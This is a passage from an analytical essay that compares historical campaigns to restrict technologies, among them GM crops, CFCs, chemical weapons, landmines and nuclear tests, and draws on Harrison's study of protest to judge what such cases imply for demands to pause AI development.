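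The ruling came too late to change much. Approvals had already resumed, so the panel recommended no remedy for the general halt. The panel also dismissed most of the other complaints about the moratorium, and the *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* from the Oakland Institute, a group critical of GM crops, stresses that the ruling did not prohibit every future moratorium. Several national bans outlasted the case, and the 2015 law gave governments a safer legal basis for refusing GM crops.

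Animal feed was a much bigger exception to the campaign's victory. Iceland, Tesco and other chains tried to extend their promises to animal feed by selling meat from animals raised without GM crops. GMWatch's *Tesco and Asda act to phase out meat and dairy products* predicted that the rest of the industry would follow, but most chains eventually gave up. Iceland's founder, Walker (2019), says in *Malcolm Walker Retail Week Columns* that they did so because separating the feed had become "prohibitively expensive". He also claims credit for keeping British food almost entirely free of GM ingredients for 21 years.

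The EU still imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya products a year, largely for animal feed and largely from countries where nearly all soya is genetically modified. It has approved dozens of GM crops for import that its own farmers may not plant. European restraint was therefore much stronger where shoppers could see a GM ingredient on a label than where labels did not reveal it and replacing it was expensive.

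The European halt also did not stop the technology elsewhere. Farmers in 29 countries planted 148 million hectares of GM crops in 2010, and the total grew to about 190 million in 2019. Nearly all of it was in a few countries, led by the United States, Brazil and Argentina. Europe's refusal probably discouraged some exporters, as it did with wheat, but companies could recover their costs in markets that stayed open.

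The most serious accusation against the campaign concerns Golden Rice, which scientists modified to produce beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists announced the rice in 2000, but no country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021. In 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates urged Greenpeace to stop opposing it. In April 2024, in a case brought by Greenpeace and a farmers' network, a Philippine appeals court revoked the rice's permits, citing a lack of scientific certainty about its safety.

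Opponents of golden rice say that vitamin supplements and a better diet already work, and that the rice was late mainly for technical reasons. They have a point about the delay, since the first version contained too little beta-carotene to be much use and breeders later had to abandon another with poor yields. But strict rules also slowed the work, and a campaign that helps to block a promising crop bears some responsibility for what happens without it. Nobody can say how many children the rice would have saved, because that depends on how many families would have eaten it.

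The campaign won much of what it demanded, although the scientific evidence that GM food was unusually dangerous was weak. The Commission's own research department concluded in a 2010 review that GM organisms are "not per se more risky" than conventionally bred plants. Opponents had better evidence for some of their other concerns, including weeds that became resistant to weedkiller and the power of a few companies over seeds, but most of the public dispute was about food safety. Ministers and supermarkets responded to what people were willing to accept, so the campaign's success is weak evidence of whether its claims were true.

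### The EU's rules on new genomic techniques

The EU has begun to narrow this legal victory. Newer methods such as CRISPR can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU's GM law also covered plants made this way. The EU adopted a separate regulation for them on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July, but the old rules still cover these plants until the new ones apply on 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

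The regulation creates two categories. The first covers plants with a limited number of changes that could have occurred through conventional breeding. Once officials verify this, they will treat the plants much like any others, with no GM risk assessment and no label on the food. The second covers plants with more complex changes, which stay under the existing GM rules. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide cannot enter the first category. Most of the original GM crops had these traits, so the exclusion, which Parliament asked for, preserves part of what the old campaign won.

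Farm interests are now clearer than they were in the 1990s. The main European farm lobby called the change a "landmark decision" (Agriland, *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*), and thirty organisations from across the food industry welcomed it. Organic producers, who may not use the plants, disagree. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, the association for Austria's GM-free food sector, complains that most of the new plants will be exempt from labelling and tracing (*Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung*, 2026). Greenpeace and two other Hungarian groups say the first category could include 94 per cent of the plants that the regulation covers (Ancsy, *Szakmai szervezetek jogi fellépést sürgetnek az új uniós génkezelési technikákkal szemben*, 2026).

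Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to annul the regulation, and a German organic seed breeder and its allies have filed a separate case. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that the EU courts published both cases in September 2026. Neither lawsuit had changed the timetable by early December, when the Commission was still preparing the detailed rules for verifying plants.

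As the campaign group GMWatch writes in its *Review 606*, the industry has not managed to remove the restrictions on older GM crops, but it has won lighter rules for newer ones, first in Britain and then in the EU. This is partly because compliance is harder to verify for the newer crops. A laboratory can detect a foreign gene in a shipment of soya, but it often cannot tell a gene-edited plant from one with the same natural mutation. The ban on older crops has lasted more than 25 years, but gene editing has made it hard to defend the line between banned and permitted crops.

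### Harrison's study of the protests

*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) studies the GM campaign to find out whether protests could bring about a US-led pause in AI development. Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours reading about GM crops, surveyed six historians, and spent about ten more hours on what makes protest movements succeed. The paper puts the protests' influence on Europe's halt at "30-50%" and compares the GM campaign with shorter studies of other technologies.

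This figure is the probability of a halt with the protests minus the probability without them. If Europe had a 40 per cent chance of halting approvals anyway, the protests would have raised it to between 70 and 90 per cent. The range is a personal judgement, though several readers found the notation confusing because it looks like a statistical confidence interval. Harrison acknowledges that causes are hard to establish in social science, and a historian who put more weight on mad cow disease could defend a much lower number.

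Harrison found some reasons for optimism. A small movement had beaten a rich industry within a few years, even though GM crops had caused no disaster. Many people already worried about AI, and small AI protests were attracting press coverage. Harrison advised campaigners to talk about injustice more than probabilities of extinction, to seek allies such as artists, and not to sabotage computer chip production.

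The main obstacle was a lack of political support. GM protesters had sympathetic parties in several European governments, whereas Harrison could not identify policymakers who supported an AI pause. Consumer pressure also looked less promising, because AI companies were not relying on short-term profits, many people used their products for free, and AI had too many uses for a boycott to cover. Harrison concluded that a pause would be difficult to win soon, but that protests might still make stricter rules more likely.

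Some readers objected that the GM campaign was a poor model because most plant scientists think Europe regulated the crops too heavily. Harrison agreed about the regulation but replied, reasonably, that campaigners can learn tactics from a movement whose aims were mistaken. The comparison of lobbying power is harder to defend. It assumed that AI companies were spending less than biotechnology companies had in the 1990s, but it dates from when investors valued OpenAI at about $30 billion, and the industry has grown enormously since.

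European governments and supermarkets kept GM crops out of fields and off shelves, but Monsanto could go on developing them for American farmers. A pause in AI development, by contrast, would have to stop companies from building new models at all, and closing one market would do that only if they could not afford to lose it. Harrison partly answers this by considering a pause imposed by the United States, which is home to the leading companies and has strategic control over the hardware. But that relies on control of production, which European campaigners never had over GM crops.

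## How well the features explain the record

Forecasts that use past campaigns to judge a new one usually rest on four premises:

1. Demands with certain features, such as a narrow scope, have succeeded more often than demands without them.
2. Those features helped to cause the successes.
3. An observer can score a new demand on the same features before anyone knows the outcome.
4. The new case is similar enough to the old ones for the pattern to hold.

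A forecast needs all four premises. For example, if narrow demands succeed only because cautious campaigners happen to make them, a campaign gains nothing by narrowing its demands. Past cases can show whether the features were associated with success and whether they helped to cause it. The other two premises depend on the new demand.

Two cases are especially hard to explain with the usual rules. States phased out ozone-depleting chemicals even though companies sold huge quantities of them, and banned chemical weapons even though the weapons had some military value.

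### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that don't catch fire or poison people. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, a gas that protects people from ultraviolet radiation, so CFCs could cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

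Environmental groups publicised the theory, and shoppers began to avoid CFC sprays. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a household products company, promised to stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that this put at risk up to a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the world's largest producer. The United States banned most CFC sprays by 1978. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on other uses in 1980, industry blocked them, and public interest faded.

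Interest revived in 1985, when British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. In September 1986 DuPont broke with other producers and supported international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe think profit was a large part of the reason. CFCs had become only marginally profitable, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that unless governments restricted CFCs. American producers had also lost about a fifth of the world market because of the American ban on sprays, and an international agreement would bind their foreign rivals too.

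Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze and then halve their production and use of five CFCs by 2000, and developing countries got ten extra years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cuts into a complete ban and extended the protocol to more chemicals.

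The protocol now has 198 parties, and they have phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. A fund to help developing countries comply had received nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023. The ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh largest since 1979, but the Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong polar winds and considers the recovery on track. However, Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and rising emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals used to make other products could delay recovery by up to a decade.

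### Whether the substitutes came first

A common explanation for this success is that industry already had substitutes. DuPont identified HFC-134a, one of the main substitutes, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the industry changed its position only after it had found substitutes.

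*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) tested this explanation by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes. It compared them with a group of chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. After 1987, patents mentioning the substitutes rose by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and articles by 500 per cent. A second statistical method gave smaller increases, of about 135 and 180 per cent.

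Patents rose gradually after governments signed the treaty in 1987. Dugoua argues that companies would have rushed to patent substitutes if they had been hiding finished ones. But some of the research was probably a response to later events. Scientists blamed CFCs for the ozone hole in March 1988, and governments agreed on much stricter limits in 1990.

The two accounts are compatible. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, but companies had not learned to make them cheaply, tested them fully for toxicity or redesigned equipment to use them. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, then stopped because they cost too much (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). MIT Technology Review reports that DuPont, by its own account, spent $500 million in the years after the treaty. An observer in 1986 should therefore have scored substitutes as only partly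 available, because scoring them as fully available would count a result of the treaty as one of its causes.

Falkner adds that companies influenced governments too. The British company ICI moved quickly to substitutes that contained no chlorine, while DuPont also invested in chlorinated ones that did a little damage to ozone. European governments later pushed for an early end to the chlorinated substitutes, and the United States was more cautious.

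The United States also had a reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. Harrison cites an estimate that acting alone would have cost the country $21 billion and given it about $3.5 trillion in benefits by preventing skin cancer deaths. Few governments think they would benefit from giving up a weapon that other countries keep.

### The military value of chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are a hard case because writers disagree about whether they were useful. Price (1995), in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, traces the weapons' unusual stigma to the meanings people came to attach to them. An article from The American Legion (2013) points out that armies usually refine a new weapon until they find situations where it helps. The taboo interrupted this process for gas, although Iraq in the 1980s and Syria more recently found tactical uses for it. But *Why Don’t We Use Chemical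 Weapons Anymore?* (2020) questions the story taught in school that the leading armies became too moral to use gas.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the value of gas depends on the enemy. Gas is most useful against people who have no masks and cannot retaliate, and less useful to a modern army fighting another modern army. Scharre and Lamberth note that Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas.

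Procurement is better evidence of what governments believed than arguments made later. Countries probably would not have built up large chemical stocks if they had thought the weapons worthless. But they also had nuclear or conventional weapons for most of the same tasks, and much of the stock was ageing by 1993, so a medium score is fair. The ban shows that states can give up a weapon with some value, but it is poor evidence that they would give up one they considered decisive.

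### Ten cases compared

These two cases and the eight campaigns make ten cases in total. The feature scores describe each demand as it stood when campaigners or governments made it, based on the tests set out at the start. A dash means the demand wasn't won, so there was no result that could last.

| Case | Military value | Narrowness | Verifiability | Parties needed | Commercial cost | Substitutes | Adoption | Restraint | Durability |
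|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1957 | High | High | Medium | 3 | Low | Few | In part | In part | Yes, for the part adopted |
| Biological weapons, 1967–72 | Low | Medium | Low | Many | Low | Yes | Yes | In part | In part |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Low | High | Medium | Dozens of laboratories | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Brief by design |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980 | High | Low | Low | 2 | Medium | Few | No | No | – |
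| Chemical weapons, 1980s | Medium | Medium | Medium | Many | Low | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Blinding lasers, 1986 | Low | High | Medium | Many | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CFCs, 1986 | None | High | High | Many | High | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landmines, 1992 | High | High | Medium | Many | Low | Some | Yes, without the largest powers | Mostly | Weakening |
| GM crops in Europe, late 1990s | None | Medium | High | 5 governments, a few chains | Medium | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
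| Autonomous weapons, 2013 | High | Low | Low | Many | Medium | Few | No | No | – |

Several of these scores are open to dispute:

- Nuclear tests have high military value because the 1957 demand included underground tests, which weapons laboratories wanted to keep.
- The biological weapons ban gets only "in part" for restraint. Scharre and Lamberth call it generally successful, but the Soviet programme was too large to treat as a minor exception.
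- The freeze scores low on verifiability because satellites could not see into weapons factories, although its supporters expected a complete halt to be easier to check than a partial one.
- CFCs needed many parties even though few companies made them, because any country outside the treaty could have started production.
- CFCs score high on verifiability because governments could calculate consumption from production, imports and exports, a definition that a negotiator describes in an oral history from ADST.
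- Landmines have high military value because armies called them indispensable in the early 1990s, before the Red Cross published its study disputing this.
- GM crops have a medium commercial cost because seed companies lost a large market while supermarkets lost very little.
- Autonomous weapons have high value because navies already relied on automatic guns in 2013, although nobody knew how useful later systems would be.

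The table gives some support to the claim that the features are associated with success. The freeze and autonomous weapons demands are the only ones that won no limits, and the only ones with low narrowness. Both also had high military value, poor verifiability and few substitutes, so the table can't show which of the four features mattered.

The other two features, the number of governments needed and the commercial cost, explain the results poorly. The CFC phase-out succeeded even though it needed nearly every country and had the highest commercial cost in the table, while the freeze needed only two governments and failed.

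### How little ten cases can show

Suppose five of ten demands succeed, and five have a feature that makes no difference, such as a catchy name. There are 252 possible sets of five demands that could have the feature, all equally likely. Only one of those sets contains all five successes, so the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 252. A set with four successes leaves out one of the five successes and includes one of the five failures, which can happen in 5 × 5 = 25 ways. The chance of matching at least four successes is therefore 26 in 252, or about 10 per cent.

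The real table has eight full or partial successes and two failures, so it contains even less information. There are 45 ways to choose two cases from ten, so the chance that narrowness would separate the two failures from the successes by luck is 1 in 45. Four cases have high military value, and the chance that both failures would be among four cases picked at random is 6 in 45, or about 13 per cent.

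These figures would be stronger evidence if someone had chosen the features before looking at the cases. A researcher who tries several features and reports the best one is more likely to find a good match by chance. With six features that are irrelevant to the outcome and unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one does at least as well as four successes out of five is 48 per cent. With twelve, the number in Crootof's combined list, it is 73 per cent.

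Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth drew up their lists of features after studying many of the weapons in the table, so those weapons cannot independently confirm the lists. Gene splicing, GM crops and CFCs are more independent tests, but they provide little evidence about military value, the feature these writers consider most important, because they had little or none.

Flexible scoring causes a similar problem. Half of irrelevant features would match at least three of the five successes. A researcher who finds exactly three can reach four by changing two disputed scores, one for a success and one for a failure. In the real table, lowering the military value of landmines to medium would cut the chance of a lucky match from 13 per cent to 7 per cent, and either score is defensible.

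The ten cases are also not independent, which makes them weaker evidence than ten unrelated cases would be. Scharre and Lamberth think successful limits make later ones easier, and they trace the bans on chemical and biological weapons to ancient rules against poison. The freeze and the test ban both depended on Washington and Moscow.

### Forgotten failures

Historians write more about campaigns that succeeded. Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control since ancient times and record only six as outright failures. Their list covers laws, treaties, negotiations and tacit restraint, so it leaves out most demands that governments ignored.

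Too many successes in a sample would make every kind of demand look more promising and inflate estimates of a campaign's overall chances, but would not by itself make narrow demands look better than broad ones. That could happen if historians also forget narrow failures more easily than broad ones. Suppose campaigners make 40 narrow demands and 40 broad ones, and ten of each succeed. If historians remember every success, 15 of the broad failures and only two of the narrow ones, narrow demands will seem to succeed 83 per cent of the time and broad ones 40 per cent.

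This is a realistic worry, because a narrow proposal can fail in a committee without anyone noticing, whereas a million people marched for the freeze. The table omits, for example, the failed attempt to ban submarines in 1921–22. Submarines are easy to define, and they had proved their value in the First World War. Adding them as an eleventh case would raise the chance that narrowness matches the outcomes by luck from 2 per cent to 5 per cent, and lower the same chance for military value from 13 per cent to 6 per cent. The two features would then explain the record about equally well.

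### Demands fitted to what states would accept

A demand may also be narrow because states had already shown what they would accept. The economist Scott Barrett's models of environmental treaties predict that countries agree only when compliance costs them little, so a treaty may mostly record what they were willing to do anyway. Dugoua accepts that the 1987 targets reflected what industry thought feasible. Negotiators similarly narrowed the test ban, leaving out underground tests to get an agreement.

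Scoring the original demand instead of the final text removes part of this problem. For example, the 1957 demand counts as only a partial success, even though the 1963 treaty passed in full. But campaigners also anticipate what governments will accept before they publish anything. The biologists who wrote the 1974 letter probably left out limits they expected their colleagues, whom they knew well, to reject. The letter may have succeeded partly because it was narrow, but the existing agreement that made such a letter possible also helped.

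### Strategy, forum and trigger events

Campaigners often give more weight to their own choices than to the features of the demand. *What Can We Learn from Past Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns?* (Bosheim, Løvold and Marsh, 2024) draws lessons about strategy from interviews and discussions with practitioners. It also reports growing concern that these campaigns are losing momentum as armed conflict increases, which suggests that even good strategy is less effective when conditions are unfavorable.

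Landmines are the best evidence that the forum matters. A ban failed in the CCW and succeeded in Ottawa 19 months later, although the mines' value, narrowness and verifiability had barely changed. However, the Ottawa treaty did not bind Russia, China or the United States, so the forum does much more to explain why the ban was adopted than whether states limited their use of mines.

Chance events mattered to the Montreal Protocol. The ozone hole broke a political stalemate more than two years before scientists established what caused the hole. According to the chief American negotiator, whose account Dugoua summarises, President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his own administration to approve the treaty. Britain, a leading opponent of limits, handed over the rotating presidency of the European Community, and more sympathetic countries took over the negotiations.

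No list of features could have predicted these events, but the features may still help show what a campaign can win if an opportunity comes. For example, the ozone hole would have helped campaigners less if nobody had known of a possible substitute for CFCs.

### Harrison's estimates of protest influence

Harrison estimated that protest raised the probability of Europe's GM halt by 30 to 50 percentage points, and also estimated its effect on the probability of other outcomes.

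| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Particular British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Reagan's change of approach to nuclear weapons in the 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, another geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear power phase-out, 2011–23 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
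| Nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's change | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international CFC rules from 1990 | 1–10 |

These figures are Harrison's judgements, made after only two to four hours on each case. The high figure for SCoPEx, which would have tested a way to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles, rests mainly on timing. Harvard's advisory committee put a test flight on hold about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, an Indigenous organisation, objected. The figure for SPICE is lower because its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent.

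Harrison's estimates tend to be higher for decisions that one university or government could make than for international agreements. This pattern is plausible, but Harrison may have expected protest to affect treaties less and scored them lower as a result. Harrison also looked for cases where protest might have worked, so the average of these estimates would not predict how much a typical protest achieves.

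### Comparisons within a single case

The best evidence that the features cause success comes from demands that succeeded only in part, because the government, the public and the period are much the same for the part that won and the part that lost. In 1963 the superpowers banned only the nuclear tests they could detect from abroad. British supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, for which they had cheap replacements, but most eventually gave up on removing GM animal feed, which was expensive to replace.

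The history of CFCs also supports the idea that substitutes help a demand succeed. The early American ban covered sprays, for which pumps were a cheap alternative, but industry defeated limits on refrigerants and other uses.

Even these comparisons rarely isolate one feature. Underground tests were harder to detect, but weapons laboratories also needed them to keep developing weapons. CFC sprays were easy to replace, but shoppers could also boycott them more easily than refrigerator coolant. Most European governments rejected a ban on CFC aerosols in the 1970s even though the same pump sprays were available to them, so a cheap substitute was not enough on its own.

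## Whether limited wins lead to wider limits

The demands that change least tend to be the easiest for campaigns to win. The blinding laser ban passed partly because armies could keep almost every laser they used. The 1963 test ban passed once it left out the underground tests that weapons laboratories wanted. A campaign with a much larger goal therefore has to decide whether a small win would bring that goal closer.

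Some campaigners argue that each win builds skills, institutions and expectations that make the next one easier. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners, recommends presenting disarmament as a series of small steps, each an achievement in itself. Others argue that a partial win satisfies the public and lets governments carry on with everything the win doesn't cover. Meyer argues that concessions make a movement harder to sustain, because mass protest seems less necessary once officials appear able to manage the problem.

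### Landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

The best evidence for the first view is the series of treaties that followed the landmine ban. One of them bans cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode on landing and can kill people years later, much as mines do. When the CCW's member governments could not agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway copied Canada's approach to landmines and invited willing governments to write a treaty outside the CCW. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008.

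The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed in July 2017. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Its supporters negotiated it at a UN conference where no state had a veto, and adopted it by 122 votes to 1.

Many of the same people worked on these treaties. The landmine and cluster munition campaigns are now a single organisation, and the founders of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons modelled it on the landmine campaign. Most of the fourteen campaigners the Harvard clinic interviewed work on several kinds of weapon.

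All three treaties commit states "never under any circumstances" to use the banned weapons (the nuclear ban's text is in the NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). This shared wording is weaker evidence that one treaty influenced the next than it may seem, because the Chemical Weapons Convention had already used the phrase in 1993. The duty to help victims is a better sign of influence. It entered disarmament law with the landmine treaty, became stronger in the cluster munitions convention, and now covers people harmed by nuclear weapons and tests.

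| Treaty | Adopted | Members in 2026 | Important states outside | Weapons members have destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 | 162 | China, India, Russia, United States | Over 55 million mines |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2008 | 112 | China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine, United States | 1.49 million munitions, containing 179 million bomblets |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states | None, because no member had any |

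Members of the cluster munitions convention have kept to it well. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any state after joining. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, which are not members, have all used the weapons recently. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine.

The nuclear treaty has had even less effect on the states that own the weapons. Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear protection, also oppose it, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). The treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration rejecting nuclear deterrence. The members agreed on a mechanism to help victims but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers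 remain outside* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons had expired that February without a replacement, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

The landmine campaign therefore seems to have made later treaties easier to adopt, but it did much less to restrain the states that most wanted the weapons. Each successive treaty had fewer members, probably because governments valued the later weapons more. The later treaties extended limits to other weapons but did not bring Russia or the United States into the landmine ban, which a wider limit on mines would have required.

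A setback to one treaty may also weaken others. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first withdrawal from any humanitarian arms control treaty, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) reports that at least 47 countries condemned the decision. Later that month, Lithuania and three neighbours recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. The first exit may have made the others easier, but fear of Russia could explain them all.

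### Testing after 1963

The aftermath of the 1963 test ban fits the second view better. By the usual counts, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain together carried out about twice as many nuclear tests after the treaty as before it. The American total went from about 330 to 700 and the Soviet total from about 220 to 490, while Britain's was nearly the same in both periods.

These totals exaggerate the change, because the later period was much longer and the earlier one included a halt of nearly three years. Excluding the halt, the American average rose from about 22 tests a year to 24, and the Soviet average fell from about 20 to 18. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but testing continued at roughly the same pace.

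The treaty's supporters in Washington had also promised to continue the underground tests it allowed, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made an energetic underground programme one condition of their support. Meyer argues more broadly that arms control helped to protect the arms race from political movements.

Public concern fell quickly. The historian Paul Boyer reported that 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did in 1964. The mass movement against testing ended, though SANE survived. The treaty was probably one cause, since it removed most of the fallout that had alarmed parents. But the Cuban missile crisis had also passed, and many activists were turning to civil rights and then to Vietnam.

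This does not mean that campaigners should have held out for a complete ban. Khrushchev refused the inspections that the Senate would have required, so the likely alternative in 1963 was continued testing in the atmosphere.

### The path to the 1996 treaty

In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the parties promised to seek an end to all nuclear tests but gave no date. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Their laboratories could still do plenty of weapons development under that limit.

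The 1963 treaty let a third of its members call a conference to amend it. In January 1991 non-nuclear states used this right to propose extending the ban to underground tests. Any amendment needed the consent of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and the American and British governments refused.

Progress came after the Cold War, when the main nuclear powers began to halt their tests. In 1993 the UN General Assembly voted unanimously to open negotiations on a complete ban (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). The talks, held in a Geneva forum that required consensus, ended without it in August 1996 because India objected. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by vote on 10 September, 33 years after the partial ban.

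Avoiding India's veto did not bring the treaty into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first. Of those states, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified it, but it is still not in force.

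Countries have refrained from nuclear testing much more than this legal record suggests. Only North Korea has tested since India and Pakistan last did in 1998, and its last test was in 2017. But this restraint is now less secure. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny.

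The 1963 partial ban was a poor first step for most of the next 33 years. It did not prevent a complete ban, but the end of the Cold War did more to bring one about than anything in the treaty.

### The radical flank effect

A campaign with a small demand usually has allies who want much more. The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's more extreme groups on support for its moderates. It is positive if the extreme groups make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they discredit the whole movement. In the movement against nuclear testing, SANE worked through conventional politics while the Committee for Non-Violent Action took direct action. Meyer notes that the leaders of the two groups hoped this division would make both more effective.

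*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the second, participants read about a climate group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. The group either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it out of 100.

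| First group's demand | Moderate group's rating after peaceful tactics | Moderate group's rating after violent tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Complete end within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Violent tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderates by about four points, which is small compared with the differences between individual participants. The extreme demand changed support for the moderates by about half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The first experiment, on animal rights, gave a similar result. In both experiments, the extreme demand sharply reduced support for the group that made it.

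This is discouraging for campaigners who hope that demanding a total ban will make a partial one look modest. But the experiments measured public opinion, and officials who bargain with several groups may pay more attention to what each one asks for. Participants also read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge probably made a positive effect more likely.

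Other results are mixed. *The Radical Flank* reports two experiments with invented newspaper articles. In one, a violent radical group increased support for the moderates, and in the other it only reduced support for the radicals. Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022, and surveys of 1,415 people in Britain before and after the protest linked greater awareness of the protesters to more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

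*They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by openly distancing themselves from radicals. Such distancing could help a campaign win a small demand, but it may also leave the movement divided when it needs to press for a larger one. None of these experiments tested how support changes after a government grants the moderate demand.

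### When a limit becomes a first step

A limited win is more likely to lead to a wider one if it makes the next step easier for those it restricts. The Montreal Protocol did this by encouraging companies to develop substitutes for CFCs. The 1963 test ban, by contrast, gave weapons laboratories a reason to get better at testing underground, so they still had much to lose from a complete ban.

Review clauses help if they have a timetable and no single government can block the result. The Montreal Protocol required members to reassess their limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. A large majority could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, without waiting for every country to ratify a new treaty. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had no timetable and gave three governments a veto over amendments. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required members to keep negotiating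 a ban on chemical weapons but set no deadline, and the ban took another 21 years.

A campaign is also more likely to survive a partial win if the harm that attracted its supporters continues. Mines continued to injure people after the CCW's compromise of May 1996, so the landmine campaign kept its supporters and later won a ban. SANE lost much of its audience in 1963, before winning its full demand. A campaign can reduce the risk of losing supporters by explaining from the start why it objects to the activities that a partial limit would leave legal.

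Standing bodies can keep an issue alive when the public loses interest. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded in 1961, employed officials to work on agreements even when there were no protests. The commission preparing for the complete test ban runs a worldwide monitoring network even though the treaty is not in force. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that the commission is short of money. Such bodies cannot make a reluctant government accept a wider limit, but they can keep expertise and equipment ready for a change in politics, which for nuclear testing took nearly thirty years.

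## Demands to halt or cap advanced AI

Campaigners against nuclear testing waited 33 years after the partial ban for a complete one. People who want to stop the development of more powerful AI think they have a few years at most, so most of them have asked for a complete halt from the start.

### The main demands

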